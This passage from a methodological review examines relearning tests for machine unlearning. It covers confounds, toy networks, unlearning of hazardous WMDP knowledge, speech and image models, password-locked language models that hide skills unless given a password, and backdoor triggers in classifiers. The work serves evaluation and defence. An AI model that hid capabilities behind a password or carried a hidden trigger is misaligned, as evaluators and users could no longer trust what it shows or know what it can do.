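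Zhou also tried to close the gap between the two histories by training the model on wrong answers at a higher learning rate. This cut the log-odds gap to about .09, but the model did no better than guessing after either history, and its perplexity on the training text rose to about 1,900. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss, so the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 1,900 equally likely tokens. Zhou excluded these runs.

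Zhou found that a model relearns a fact it still half remembers slightly faster than a matched fact it never learned. The difference was less than one update, in one fairly small model with one training recipe. It is not known whether the same holds for a fact that has vanished from the output entirely. Unlearning also differs from ordinary forgetting because it trains the model directly against the fact, so the experiment's design is more likely to carry over to unlearning than the 18 per cent figure is.

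### Repair mistaken for recovery

Unlearning can damage much more than its target, and a short fine-tuning run may repair the damage, raising the score on the forgotten subject along with scores on other subjects. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, for example, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) applied a range of unlearning methods to several models to remove the hazardous biology and computer security knowledge covered by WMDP. They then fine-tuned each model for five passes through 50 documents from the forget set, and tested it on the hazardous subjects and on a broad set of exam questions from other subjects.

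The table gives accuracy for three of these cases, averaging biology and security. Guessing would give .25.

| Model and method | Hazardous: original | Unlearned | Relearned | Other subjects: original | Unlearned | Relearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, RMU | .570 | .294 | .568 | .657 | .647 | .646 |
| Zephyr-7B, gradient ascent | .546 | .245 | .410 | .604 | .263 | .545 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, gradient ascent | .570 | .257 | .257 | .657 | .268 | .287 |

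When Zephyr was trained on fifty documents about biology and computer security, its accuracy rose by more than 16 points on the hazardous subjects and from .263 to .545 on other subjects. The documents can't have taught it that much history, law and mathematics, and Ataee and Triantafillou read the result as the repair of a collapsed model. The gain on the hazardous subjects therefore doesn't by itself show that gradient ascent had merely hidden the knowledge. Zephyr regained about 83 per cent of what it had lost on other subjects and only about 55 per cent of what it had lost on the hazardous ones, so nothing suggests that the hazardous knowledge returned especially quickly.

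Some of the hazardous knowledge may well have survived, as the general knowledge evidently did, but the rise in accuracy can't be used to show this. A model that had never learned the hazardous material would also have scored above chance after the same damage and repair, if it could answer some of the questions from ordinary biology. An untaught model that hasn't been damaged is a poor comparison because it has nothing to repair. A fairer test would put the untaught model through the same unlearning procedure before relearning, then compare the two models.

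RMU on Llama gives a much clearer result. Accuracy on the hazardous subjects returned almost to its original level while accuracy on other subjects stayed flat, so general repair cannot explain the recovery. But accuracy also rose on exam questions in neighbouring fields, from .600 to .775 in biology and from .500 to .750 in computer security. These tests had few questions, so the figures are rough, but they suggest that RMU had also disturbed knowledge of neighbouring fields and that relearning restored it. Questions from neighbouring fields are therefore a stricter control than a general exam.

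Llama's results after gradient ascent could lead to the opposite error. It recovered nothing on the hazardous subjects because it hardly recovered at all. With the same unlearning method and relearning recipe, Zephyr seemed to have kept the knowledge and Llama seemed to have lost it, but neither conclusion would be safe.

Relearning on unrelated text, which Xu and colleagues tried in some of their runs, could work by repairing general damage or by removing a block. Measuring general accuracy before and after the training distinguishes the two.

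### Some models are faster learners

Two healthy models with similar scores can still differ in how fast they learn things new to both. Schulz (2026), in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, deliberately produced such a difference by training pairs of identical copies of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, on a game in which the model gives two answers, each A or B. One copy usually got a reward when it answered B and then A, and seldom otherwise. The other copy received the same rewards in the same order, whatever it answered. After 64 updates, both copies learned a new version of the game with different answer tokens.

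In all eight pairs, the copy whose rewards had depended on its answers learned the new game faster. On average, its expected reward rose 4.02 percentage points more than the other copy's. For two of the four answer sequences, it started behind by 2.36 and 0.88 points of probability, but after four updates it was ahead by 9.66 and 12.21 points.

The copies had practised different answers, which might have explained the difference. Schulz therefore ran another experiment in which both copies trained on the same prewritten answers and received the same number of rewards. Only the link between answers and rewards differed. The new task required three answers in a row from three options, in a new format. The copy with meaningful rewards gained 8.67 points more and did better in all 16 pairs.

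Neither copy had seen the new tasks before, so neither had a memory of them to recover. In a relearning test, a difference in learning speed like this one would look just like savings. The models are small and the tasks are toy games. Nobody has shown that unlearning produces an effect of the same size. But a suppressed model has always had some training that the untaught model lacks, and its original training may also have built general features that help with many tasks.

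Testing both models on fresh items can expose such a difference, but one new task may not be enough. When Schulz repeated the first experiment from eight other starting models, the average advantage was 3.02 points. For one answer sequence, however, it was 0.61, with a confidence interval that included zero. A tester who chose that sequence as the control would have missed the general difference. It is safer to use several control tasks that match the forgotten one as closely as possible in format and difficulty. Zhou's design needs no separate control for this because every model contains facts with different histories.

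Learning speed can also depend on how a model divides its calculation among its weights. For example, a tiny network might compute a × b × x, where a and b are weights and x is the input. It gives the same output with a = 1 and b = 1 as with a = 10 and b = 0.1. But a small gradient step changes the output by an amount proportional to a² + b², which is 2 for the first version and about 100 for the second, so the second learns about fifty times as fast.

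Schulz removed this difference before testing by rescaling the incoming weights of each trained hidden unit to a standard size and adjusting the outgoing weights to compensate, which left both copies' outputs unchanged. Few relearning tests include this step, but it might help when unlearning has greatly enlarged some of a suppressed model's weights.

### Learning rates and leftovers

Using the same optimiser settings for every model makes a comparison fair only at those settings. Ataee and Triantafillou used a single learning rate and point out that a stronger attack would recover more from every model. Only tests at a range of learning rates can show whether the models would keep the same ranking. Step counts from different papers are even harder to compare. The reasons O'Brien and colleagues list include differences in models, training data, text length, batch size and other settings.

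Many training runs begin with a warm-up, during which the learning rate rises from near zero to its full value. *Lost but not erased* (2026), which looks for traces of a forgotten language in speech models, uses a shortened warm-up of 1,000 updates because the models had already been trained. It measures progress every 100 updates and interpolates between the two nearest measurements.

A warm-up is the same for both models but changes the size of the saving. If the learning rate rises in a straight line over 1,000 updates, the first n updates add up to about n²/2,000 updates at the full rate. Suppose one model reaches the threshold after 200 updates and another after 400. The saving is 50 per cent counted in updates, but the runs amount to 20 and 80 updates at the full rate, a saving of 75 per cent. Both figures are correct, and a reader needs the schedule to know which one a paper reports.

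The optimiser's saved state can also bias the result. Adam, the most common optimiser for language models, keeps running averages of recent gradients and of their squares. With typical settings, each update keeps 90 per cent of the first average and 99.9 per cent of the second. If a tester carried Adam's state over from unlearning, the old average gradient would keep pushing the model away from the behaviour. About two thirds of it would remain after four updates, which is roughly how many Zhou's fresh facts took to learn.

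The average of squared gradients lasts far longer, and about 90 per cent of it remains after 100 updates. Adam divides each step by the square root of this average. If unlearning produced very large gradients, relearning steps would stay small for a long time, and a hidden capability could seem to be gone. If the last gradients of unlearning were very small, the first relearning steps would be too large. Schulz, like Zhou, avoided the problem by starting every run on a new task with a new optimiser.

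### How much can chance explain?

Training the same model twice with different random seeds gives different results, and the difference can be larger than the effect under study. *In-Cell Learning* (2026), an experiment in teaching facts to language models, reports that the share of facts recalled had a standard deviation of about 2 to 11 percentage points across seeds. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), changing only the seed across three runs of a 35-billion-parameter model affected the results more than any change to the data or recipe did. That model sends each token through only some of its parts, which may make its results unusually variable.

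Suppose that scores in a relearning test, measured after a fixed number of updates, have a standard deviation of 7 points between seeds. The difference between two independent runs then has a standard deviation of 7 × √2, or about 10 points. Even if two models learned equally fast, their scores would differ by at least 10 points about a third of the time.

Training both models on the same examples in the same order reduces the noise in the comparison, because an easy selection of examples helps both. In *In-Cell Learning* the seed also determines which facts the model has to learn, so some of the spread between seeds comes from the facts rather than the training. Methods that share a seed also share the facts, so comparisons between them are more precise than you would expect from the spread.

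How many runs are enough depends on what counts as one observation. Zhou's confidence intervals come from resampling the 192 test facts within each trained model. They show how well the test measured the saving in that model, but they can't show whether another training run would give the same result. Only the three seeds bear on that. If there were no real effect and each seed were equally likely to favour either history, all three would agree in direction one time in four. With n independent runs, the chance that all of them point the same way is:

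2 / 2ⁿ

It takes six runs to bring the p-value below .05. Schulz's eight pairs give .0078, and the 16 pairs give about .00003. Because the first eight pairs all came from one starting model, Schulz then trained eight more starting models and counted each as a single observation. *Lost but not erased* likewise computes its confidence intervals by resampling whole models. For a large language model, six training histories may cost too much, and a tester who has only one should say so and not treat hundreds of test questions as a substitute for more runs.

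In the following table, "too large" means the suppressed model seems to have kept more than it did, and "too small" means it seems to have kept less.

| Confound | Error in the apparent saving | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Relearning data that teach the behaviour | Too large if the score is read without a comparison | Held-out items and an untaught model |
| Suppressed model starts higher | Too small for gains near the ceiling, too large for steps to a threshold | Adjust for starting level, or compare items that start level |
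| Suppressed model starts below guessing | Too large for gains | Count gains from the level of guessing |
| Familiar names and answers | Too large | Same names and answers, never linked |
| Familiar question or format | Too large | Score only among the possible answers, and include a history with a wrong answer |
| General damage that relearning repairs | Too large | Test neighbouring and general subjects before and after, and put the untaught model through the same unlearning |
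| General damage that remains | Too small | Exclude models that no longer work |
| Different overall ability to learn | Either | Several new tasks that neither model has seen |
| Different scale of weights | Either | Standardise the scale without changing the outputs |
| Learning rate and warm-up | Either | Same schedule for both models, and several rates |
| Leftover optimiser state | Often too small | New optimiser for every run |
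| Variation between seeds | Either | Paired runs with several seeds, counting each trained model once |

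## What in the network makes relearning fast?

Models with the same output can learn at very different speeds because they start from different weights, as the tiny network with output a × b × x showed. We can also use this network to work through by hand how suppression can leave a behaviour quick to relearn.

### Two weights

The network multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b, so for an input of 1 its output is ab. The behaviour is an output of 1, and the loss is (1 − ab)² / 2. The gradient for each weight contains the other weight:

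gradient for a = −(1 − ab) × b

gradient for b = −(1 − ab) × a

With a learning rate of 0.1, each step adds 0.1 × (1 − ab) × b to a, and 0.1 × (1 − ab) × a to b.

Suppose the original model had a = 1 and b = 1, which gives the right output. A developer then froze b, much as Kaleem froze some layers of a language model, and trained a down to 0. The suppressed model starts relearning with a = 0, b = 1 and an output of 0. The untaught model starts with a = b = 0.1 and an output of 0.01. The two models are hard to tell apart from their outputs alone.

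In the first step, the suppressed model adds 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.1 to a and nothing to b, and its output rises from 0 to 0.1. The untaught model adds 0.1 × 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.0099 to each weight, and its output rises from 0.01 to about 0.012. The suppressed model's output rises nearly fifty times as much, although the two models' errors were almost the same.

| Gradient steps | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 34 |
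|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressed model | .00 | .10 | .44 | .76 | .92 | .97 | 1.00 |
| Untaught model | .01 | .01 | .03 | .06 | .15 | .33 | .90 |

The suppressed model passes .90 at step 15 and the untaught model at step 34, a saving of 56 per cent. In the suppressed model, b is already large, so a gets a large gradient from the start. In the untaught model, the gradient on each weight is small because the other weight is small. The untaught model takes 15 steps to reach .15 but only 19 more to reach .90, because by then both weights have grown.

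Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, studied this two-weight model as the simplest case of a network with several layers. For equal starting weights and a target of 1, their formula for the time it takes to get from output u₀ to output u is:

steps = 1 / (2 × learning rate) × ln [u(1 − u₀) / (u₀(1 − u))]

With the numbers above, this is 5 × ln 891, or about 34. Their formulas are exact only for networks whose layers just multiply and add. They also trained networks with a curved activation function on the same task and got similar learning curves, though they expect the similarity to depend on the problem.

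In *From Lazy to Rich* (2024), Dominé, Anguita and colleagues extend the analysis to whole layers that start at different scales. A large imbalance between the layers lets a network learn while its internal features hardly change. If all the weights start small and balanced, the features have to develop first, which produces the slow start and sudden rise of the untaught model. In the suppressed model, b rises only from 1 to 1.23, and most of the change is in a.

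The speed of relearning depends on the developer's choice to freeze b. If the developer had instead trained both weights towards an output of 0, they would have shrunk together, because they started equal, and both would have been about 0.1 after nearly 500 steps. The suppressed model would then have had the same weights as the untaught one and needed the same 34 steps to learn the behaviour. Training both weights would still have removed the behaviour from the output, but it would also have made the behaviour slow to return.

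### The same weight from a different task

Consider a third network that never learned the behaviour. It has a second input with its own weight, c, and both inputs pass through b:

output = (a × first input + c × second input) × b

The network's developer trained it only on the second input, until c = 1 and b = 1. The first input was always 0 during this training, so a had no gradient and stayed at its starting value of 0. A tester then trains the network to give an output of 1 for the first input alone. The network starts with a = 0 and b = 1, like the suppressed model, so its output also reaches .9 in 15 steps.

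This network is learning the behaviour for the first time, and it learns quickly because another task happened to need the same b. The suppressed model shows a real saving of 56 per cent over the network with two small weights, but no saving over the network that learned b elsewhere. The 56 per cent saving therefore doesn't show that the suppressed model had stored anything specific to the behaviour.

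Language models probably reuse much of their machinery across tasks. The features that help a model recall one person's birth city also help with other people and other cities. A randomly initialised network has none of these features, so almost any pretrained model would learn the city faster than it would. A comparison model therefore needs to have learned what the suppressed model learned from other tasks, but not the behaviour itself.

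### A language the model no longer recognises

*Lost but not erased* includes a comparison of this kind in its speech experiment, which imitates international adoption, where children lose their first language but may later relearn its sounds unusually quickly. The researchers trained speech-recognition models with about 109 million weights, using roughly 1,000 hours of recordings in each of German, French and English. In the main example, they trained a model on German for 8,400 updates and then switched it abruptly to French.

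A speech model of this type has an encoder, which turns sound into internal features, and a decoder, which turns those features into text. To track how the model lost German, the researchers connected the encoder, as it changed during French training, to the decoder from the German stage. After 4,000 updates on French, this combination predicted 25.9 per cent of the next word pieces correctly. With randomly shuffled audio features it got 25.4 per cent, so the encoder's features were almost useless to the German decoder. In French, the model finally reached 93.6 per cent, compared with 93.7 per cent for a model trained only on French.

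The researchers then taught German to three kinds of model and counted the steps each needed to reach 70 per cent accuracy. Models that had learned German and then French needed 14.3 per cent fewer steps than models that had learned only French (95 per cent confidence interval 12.3 to 16.2), and 12.8 per cent fewer than models that had learned English and then French (10.9 to 14.8). The English-then-French models correspond to the network that learned b from a different task, because they had experience with another language and with switching languages, but not with German.

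Together, the two figures imply that the English-then-French models were only about 1.7 per cent faster than the French-only ones, so most of the saving depended on having learned German in particular. The saving was still modest, since a model that had kept all its German behind a block near the output would probably have relearned it much faster.

To locate what had survived of the German training, the researchers exchanged groups of encoder layers between the German-then-French and French-only models. The exchanged layers didn't fit their new models exactly, so the researchers first trained a few connecting weights on French for 2,000 steps, then trained the combined models on German. Exchanging the first four of the twelve layers had the largest effect, removing much of the advantage from the earlier German training. These layers come before the ones in which individual speech sounds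 are easiest to identify, so what survived was probably sensitivity to acoustic detail rather than German words or even complete German speech sounds.

Consistent with this, a comparison of internal features found a trace of German in the first four layers and hardly any in the other eight. On average, the trace peaked after 5,000 to 6,700 updates of German training and was slightly weaker after 8,400.

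The researchers suggest that early features last because changing them disturbs everything the later layers have built on them, while a change near the top affects little else. The experiment's design may also have helped preserve early features. The switch to French replaced the list of word pieces, so weights near the output had to take on new meanings, but the first layers still received human speech.

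### Pictures that return without retraining on them

The speech models had to retrain on German before they could recognise it. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) studied image classifiers that recovered forgotten examples without training on any of them.

Siddiqui and colleagues' main experiments used ResNet-18, a network with about 11 million weights, and CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs. The forget set was 500 pictures of aeroplanes, a tenth of that class. They used published scores to pick the least typical pictures, because a classifier will recognise a typical aeroplane it has never seen from its resemblance to the others, leaving nothing to unlearn or relearn. A classifier retrained without the 500 pictures got slightly less than half of them right.

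After unlearning, many of the suppressed classifiers scored around 50 per cent on the forgotten pictures, as did the retrained classifier. Siddiqui and colleagues then fine-tuned all of them on the retain set alone, for ten passes at a low learning rate. Accuracy on the forgotten pictures rose to nearly 100 per cent after several of the unlearning methods, including SCRUB, circuit breaking and random relabelling, which trains the classifier on random labels for the forget set. The retrained classifier stayed at about 50 per cent.

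The retain set contains none of the forgotten pictures, and the retrained classifier learned nothing about them from it, so the suppressed classifiers must have kept something from the original training. This experiment has both held-out items and a model that had never trained on them, two safeguards that Deeb and Roger could not combine for pretrained facts.

In further runs, Siddiqui and colleagues added 10 or 100 of the forgotten pictures to the fine-tuning data and measured accuracy on the rest. When the forgotten pictures were all aeroplanes, the retrained classifier improved slightly, since training on one atypical aeroplane can help a little with recognising another. When the 500 atypical pictures came from all ten classes, the retrained classifier no longer improved, while many of the suppressed classifiers still reached nearly 100 per cent.

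Another experiment replaced the retain set with pictures the classifier had never seen. After unlearning with SCRUB, fine-tuning on these pictures restored less accuracy than fine-tuning on the retain set, although the gap narrowed as more forgotten pictures were added to the fine-tuning data. The retain set may restore more because the original weights already fitted it very well, so training on it again moves the network back towards those weights.

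### Distance and barriers

Siddiqui and colleagues suspected that the vulnerable classifiers had not moved far enough from the original model. They measured the straight-line distance between the two sets of weights:

distance = √(sum over all weights of (new value − old value)²)

SCRUB, circuit breaking and random relabelling left the weights close to their starting values. Two methods that fine-tune on the retain set while shrinking the weights moved them farther, and the resulting models recovered the forgotten pictures less readily.

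The second measure was linear mode connectivity, which concerns what lies between two models. The tester mixes their weights in varying proportions,

mixed weights = (1 − t) × first model's weights + t × second model's weights,

and measures the error of the mixed model as t goes from 0 to 1. If the error stays about as low as at the ends, the two models are linearly mode connected. If it rises in between, a barrier separates them. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019) defines the height of the barrier as the highest error along the line minus the average error of the two end models, and treats anything under 2 percentage points as no barrier.

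The two-weight network shows how a barrier can arise. The settings a = b = 1 and a = b = −1 both give an output of 1, but halfway between them both weights are 0, so the output is too. By contrast, a = b = 1 and a = 0.8, b = 1.25 also give 1, and halfway between them the output is about 1.01.

Siddiqui and colleagues found a barrier between the original classifier and the retrained one, although both started from the same random weights. They found no barrier between the original and the classifier treated with SCRUB, but they did find one for the classifiers that resisted relearning better. A suppressed model with no barrier has apparently stayed in the same low-loss region as the original, where further training can easily bring it back.

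To test the idea more directly, Siddiqui and colleagues designed methods that push the weights away from their original values. One adds random noise to every weight and then repairs the classifier on the retain set, and another rewards distance during training. Both resisted relearning better than existing methods. A third method trains for a high loss at the midpoint between the two models. On CIFAR-10 it created the largest barrier but moved the weights relatively little, and it resisted relearning less than the other two. They conclude that distance predicts resistance more reliably than the barrier does.

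These experiments are stronger evidence than a correlation across existing methods, but adding distance also lowered accuracy. The most resistant classifiers were the least accurate on ordinary test pictures, so some of their resistance may come from general damage. The results also depended on the settings, since the method that rewards distance lost its resistance when Siddiqui and colleagues applied it unchanged to ResNet-34, a network almost twice as large.

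*Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a similar pattern in language models. Its method changes the weights much more than two other methods do, especially in the later half of the network, and is much more resistant to relearning.

### Which weights moved, and in which direction

Distance from the original weights cannot fully explain relearning speed. In the two-weight network, the setting a = 0, b = −1 is 2.24 away from the original a = b = 1, while the untaught setting a = b = 0.1 is only 1.27 away. Yet the more distant setting relearns in 15 steps, while the nearer one takes 34. The more distant setting can relearn quickly because flipping the sign of both weights doesn't change their product. Ordinary unlearning is unlikely to flip signs like this, which may be why distance often predicts relearning speed in practice.

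*Distance Is Not Enough* tests distance as a predictor on 30 unlearned Llama models that still worked properly. It uses Spearman's rank correlation, which is −1 if two measures rank the models in opposite orders and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The correlation with the amount of forgotten material that returned was only −.36 for distance, but −.78 for the researchers' own measure of which weights the unlearning had changed. When they left out the unlearning method they had built on that measure, the correlations were −.10 for distance and −.74 for their measure.

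The alternative measure is high if the changes fall on weights that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set. It estimates how much a weight matters by combining the weight's size with the strength of the activation that enters it. The argument for this measure is that a weight's gradient is proportional to the incoming activation, so if text from the retain set hardly activates that input, training on such text can hardly move the weight back. The argument is weaker if the relearning data include forgotten material, because that material activates the input again.

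The measure is better at separating two kinds of unlearning than at ranking similar methods. Methods that set selected weights to zero score far higher than those that slightly change most weights, and much of the correlation may come from this difference. In the smaller Llama model, for example, one zeroing method moved the weights farther than a more selective version did (a distance of about 121 against 81), yet the model recovered more of the forgotten material.

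The direction of recovery is easier to study in a network whose weights people can interpret. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer networks on logical formulas. Each network receives a set of on/off inputs and must detect whether all the inputs in at least one group, called a clause, are on. After training, the clauses are visible as patterns in the first layer's weights.

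Kodama and colleagues erased a clause and compared its pattern with the earlier one using cosine distance, which is 0 for two patterns that point in the same direction and 1 for unrelated ones. After gradient ascent, the distance in the neurons that detect clauses was .000, even though the network no longer recognised the clause. They then trained the network further, either on the erased clause or only on the others, and measured how long it took to detect the erased clause in 80 per cent of cases.

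| Method of erasure | Distance from original pattern | Median epochs, training on the erased clause | Runs that recovered within 60 epochs, training on the other clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | .000 | 7 | 46% |
| Subtracting the learned weight change | .004 | 10 | 83% |
| Distillation without the clause | 1.013 | 17 | 0% |

The distilled networks had developed new patterns, and training on other clauses never brought the erased one back. This fits the slow relearning that Lee and colleagues found in distilled language models.

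Kodama and colleagues tested whether training on other clauses might restore the erased one by accident, because erasure is so delicate that any small disturbance undoes it. They split the weight change during recovery into a part along the line of the earlier erasure and a part at right angles to it. On average, the part along that line was between 91 and 100 per cent as long as the whole change. For a clause of four inputs, a change in a random direction would average about 42 per cent. So further training mostly moved the weights along the line of the erasure. The figure would be equally high if they had moved still farther from the original, but the return of the clause indicates that they moved back.

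### A feature below the threshold

Restoring a behaviour sometimes takes even less than small changes to many weights. *Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) describes a small network in which changing one number restores most of the behaviour.

The network compresses 16 features into four internal values and then reconstructs all 16. The score for each output includes a bias, a constant that training can adjust. The score then passes through a ReLU, which leaves positive scores unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. Suppose the score for feature B is 0.8 × B − 1, where −1 is the bias. The score is −0.2 if B is 1 and −1 if B is 0, so the output is 0 in both cases and the network can't detect B. Raising the bias to −0.1 changes the outputs to 0.7 and 0, and the network detects B again.

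Samanta and colleagues froze the part of such networks that compresses the input, then trained the rest to keep the output for B near zero. They scored detection by the chance that an input containing B gets a higher output than one without it, counting ties as half, so .5 means guessing. The average across 100 suppressed networks was .505. Restoring the bias saved before suppression raised it to .815. In a separate group of 30 networks, the average was .853 before suppression, and restoring both the output weights and the bias returned it to that level.

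A higher output alone would not have shown that B had returned. As a control, Samanta and colleagues replaced the ReLU with the absolute value of the score. In the invented example, this would give .2 when B is present and 1 when it is absent, so the output rises but is higher when B is absent. In their networks the detection score was .159, much worse than guessing. A relearning test can go wrong in the same way if the forgotten behaviour is the right response to every question in it.

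The bias worked so well because part of the network was frozen. When Samanta and colleagues let that part train at the same rate as the rest, restoring the bias gave only .501. B's contribution to the internal values had shrunk from .2 to .0023. Some trace of B remained, since a flexible classifier could still detect it from those values with a score of .722, down from .931.

Most of this shrinkage did not depend on the penalty on B's own output. In another experiment, Samanta and colleagues unfroze the network and trained it only to reconstruct the 15 other features. B's contribution again fell almost to zero. When they repeated the training with B absent from every input, its contribution stayed at exactly .2. In these data B is unrelated to the other features, so any effect it has on their outputs is an error that training removes.

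Training on retained material therefore had opposite effects in different networks. It restored performance on atypical aeroplanes and erased clauses, but it weakened B. Perhaps it tends to restore what shares useful structure with the retained tasks and weaken what only interferes with them, although the clauses in Kodama and colleagues' table shared no inputs.

Samanta and colleagues restored a saved number and did not run a relearning test. Gradient descent might have trouble finding the same repair. If B's score is negative for every input, the ReLU's output and gradient are both zero, so training on B's output gives gradient descent no direction to start in. The untaught network with a = b = 0 would have the same problem, because each weight's gradient has the other weight as a factor.

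### What "residual pathway" can mean

The experiments suggest that a residual pathway can take at least three forms, with different expected results in a relearning test.

| Form | What remains | What a tester would expect |
|---|---|---|
| Intact circuit behind a block | The whole computation that produces the behaviour | A very large saving, and the return of held-out items that share the block |
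| Nearby weights | A disturbed version of the computation, close to the original weights | A large saving, and often some recovery from training on retained data |
| Low-level features | General parts that the behaviour used | A modest saving, little return of unrelated held-out facts, and faster learning of related new tasks |

The bias in Samanta and colleagues' network is a clear example of a block. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) describes something similar in language models. During unlearning, some neurons, which the paper calls "spurious unlearning neurons", learn to keep the target knowledge out of the output, but the knowledge remains in the model. Removing these neurons' influence, or training against it, would let the existing computation reach the output again.

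Unlearning may leave the weights near the original without adding a separate block. In that case, it shifts many weights by small amounts, and relearning shifts them back. Siddiqui and colleagues' classifiers may be an example, but the measurements don't rule out a block, because adding one could also leave the weights close to the original. In the two-weight network, both descriptions apply, because setting a = 0 blocks the output and is also a small change from the original weights.

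Low-level features are the hardest to interpret, because a model may also learn them from other tasks. The comparison with English-then-French models shows that the speech models had kept something specific to German, but it was far from knowledge of the language.

The distinction matters for the woman who wants her birth city removed. If an intact circuit still connects her name with Lisbon, the model holds the fact, and someone who doesn't know it might recover it by training the model on other people's birth cities. If only general features for names and cities remain, the model may learn "Lisbon" quickly when someone supplies it, but nobody could extract the answer from those features alone. Testing held-out facts can help tell the two cases apart, as can changing particular layers or weights and measuring how much of the saving disappears.

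## Does the test work for refusals, backdoors and other trained behaviours?

Relearning tests work well for backdoors, which are hidden responses to a secret trigger, and for skills such as counting, which apply to many cases, unlike a single fact such as a person's birth city. The tests are much less informative about tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests, which determine which of several possible answers a model gives. This is because a model that never had a tendency can often acquire it in a few training steps.

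### Skills that fine-tuning covers up

In 2023 Jain and colleagues ran relearning tests on skills. They trained small language models on artificial strings, each with an instruction such as to count the letter a. They then fine-tuned the models for 10,000 iterations to count b instead, and some of them stopped counting a. They then trained the models to count a again and compared them with a model that had learned to count b but never a, and so could already read the strings and the instructions.

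Models that had often counted b during pretraining could count a well again within 100 to 1,000 iterations. Models that had rarely counted b took about 3,000. The comparison model needed 4,500 iterations to reach perfect accuracy, and reached it only at the higher of two learning rates. Pretraining therefore saved roughly 78 per cent or more of the iterations when b had been common, but only about a third when b had been rare.

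The difference probably comes from what fine-tuning did to the original skill. In some of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more b than a, so a model that could barely count b could get the right answer by counting a and adding one. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons from such models restored the original count, because the old skill was still running and fine-tuning had added a small correction to it.

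Jain and colleagues also tested models that write children's stories. They pretrained these models to include features such as a twist on request, fine-tuned them not to write twists, and then trained them to write twists again. One of the suppressed models started level with a control that had seen no twists in pretraining:

| Training iterations | 0 | 30 | 300 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressed model, stories with a twist | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
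| Untaught model, stories with a twist | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The excess gain is 25 percentage points after both 30 and 300 iterations, but by 3,000 the untaught model is slightly ahead. Nearly all the percentages in this experiment are multiples of one sixteenth, so each may be based on only 16 stories. If so, the gap after 30 iterations is the difference between nine stories and five. The training loss is stronger evidence, because within 30 to 300 iterations it fell to a level that the control never reached.

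Held-out items are difficult to construct for skills, but *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) avoids this problem by leaving out a whole type of situation. The study took models that predict chess moves and removed their ability to respond when the king is in check. Training then resumed without any target moves from positions in check. Within 12 steps, models that had unlearned the ability through gradient ascent reached .81 to .91 on the study's measure of it, while the scores of models that had never trained on such positions changed by less than .03. The data couldn't have taught the skill in 12 steps, so most of the skill must have survived the unlearning.

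### Skills hidden behind a password

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, hid skills in language models to find out whether fine-tuning would uncover them. They trained the models to solve problems well if the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then fine-tuned the models on good solutions, without the password, and tested them on other problems.

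One worked solution was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance in programming and mathematics, but multiple-choice exam questions took a few hundred examples. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a multiple-choice answer is less informative and easier to memorise. Choosing one of four letters supplies at most two bits of information, whereas a program gives the model a long series of tokens to predict.

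All the skills were intact behind the password, yet recovering them took anywhere from one example to several hundred. The number of examples therefore doesn't measure how much of a skill has survived, at least not across different types of task. It also differs from the number of gradient steps, because the researchers trained for many passes through the same few examples.

The quality of the examples mattered too. When the task was to explain the mistake in a piece of code, fine-tuning on reference explanations never restored full performance, probably because the models couldn't imitate them well. Fine-tuning on explanations in the style the locked model had originally learned restored almost all of its performance. A tester with only the reference explanations might have concluded that part of the skill was gone.

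Fine-tuning on one recognisable group of problems also unlocked others, including some locked with a different password. This resembles the return of held-out facts and probably has a similar cause, which is that the training removes a shared tendency to answer badly. Greenblatt and colleagues did not test a model that had never been taught the skill, but this matters little here because a model could not learn to program from one solution. Password-locking is designed to leave the skill intact, whereas ordinary unlearning may damage it. The experiment therefore shows that fine-tuning can recover an intact skill, but it is weaker evidence about a damaged one.

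### Backdoors

A backdoored image classifier labels ordinary pictures correctly but puts any picture containing the trigger, such as a small checkerboard patch in one corner, into a class the attacker chose. Backdoors are convenient for relearning tests because an untaught model is easy to obtain by training the same network on clean data, which doesn't teach it to link the patch to that class.

In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024), Min, Qin and colleagues trained classifiers with four kinds of backdoor and cleaned them with several published methods. They then retrained each classifier for five passes through 1,000 pictures, at most ten of which had both the trigger and the attacker's label. For two of the triggers, the table gives the share of triggered test pictures that the classifiers put in the attacker's class.

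| Classifier | Patch: before retraining | Patch: after | Faint noise: before | Faint noise: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never had a backdoor | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.9% | 8.1% |
| Cleaned by removing neurons | 4.2% | 100% | 0.3% | 54.9% |
| Cleaned by fine-tuning that shifts internal features | 0.8% | 100% | 0.8% | 99.9% |
| Cleaned with the real trigger and correct labels | 0.9% | 1.1% | 3.4% | 4.9% |

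Before retraining, nobody could have picked out the untaught classifier from these figures. Afterwards, the difference is about as large as it could be. The method in the last row requires knowing the exact trigger, so defenders can seldom use it, but its result is a useful check on the test because it shows that a model that once had a backdoor doesn't automatically relearn it fast. However, that model, unlike the untaught one, had been trained to ignore the trigger, so its low score could reflect resistance to relearning the backdoor as well as removal of it.

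The comparison depends heavily on how many pictures contain the trigger. Only five of the 1,000 pictures had the patch, and Min and colleagues warn that using ten would have considerably raised the success rate in the clean classifier too. With enough triggered pictures, every model learns the backdoor and the difference disappears. It makes sense to start with the model that was never taught the behaviour, find out how much data it can be trained on without learning it, and stay below that amount.

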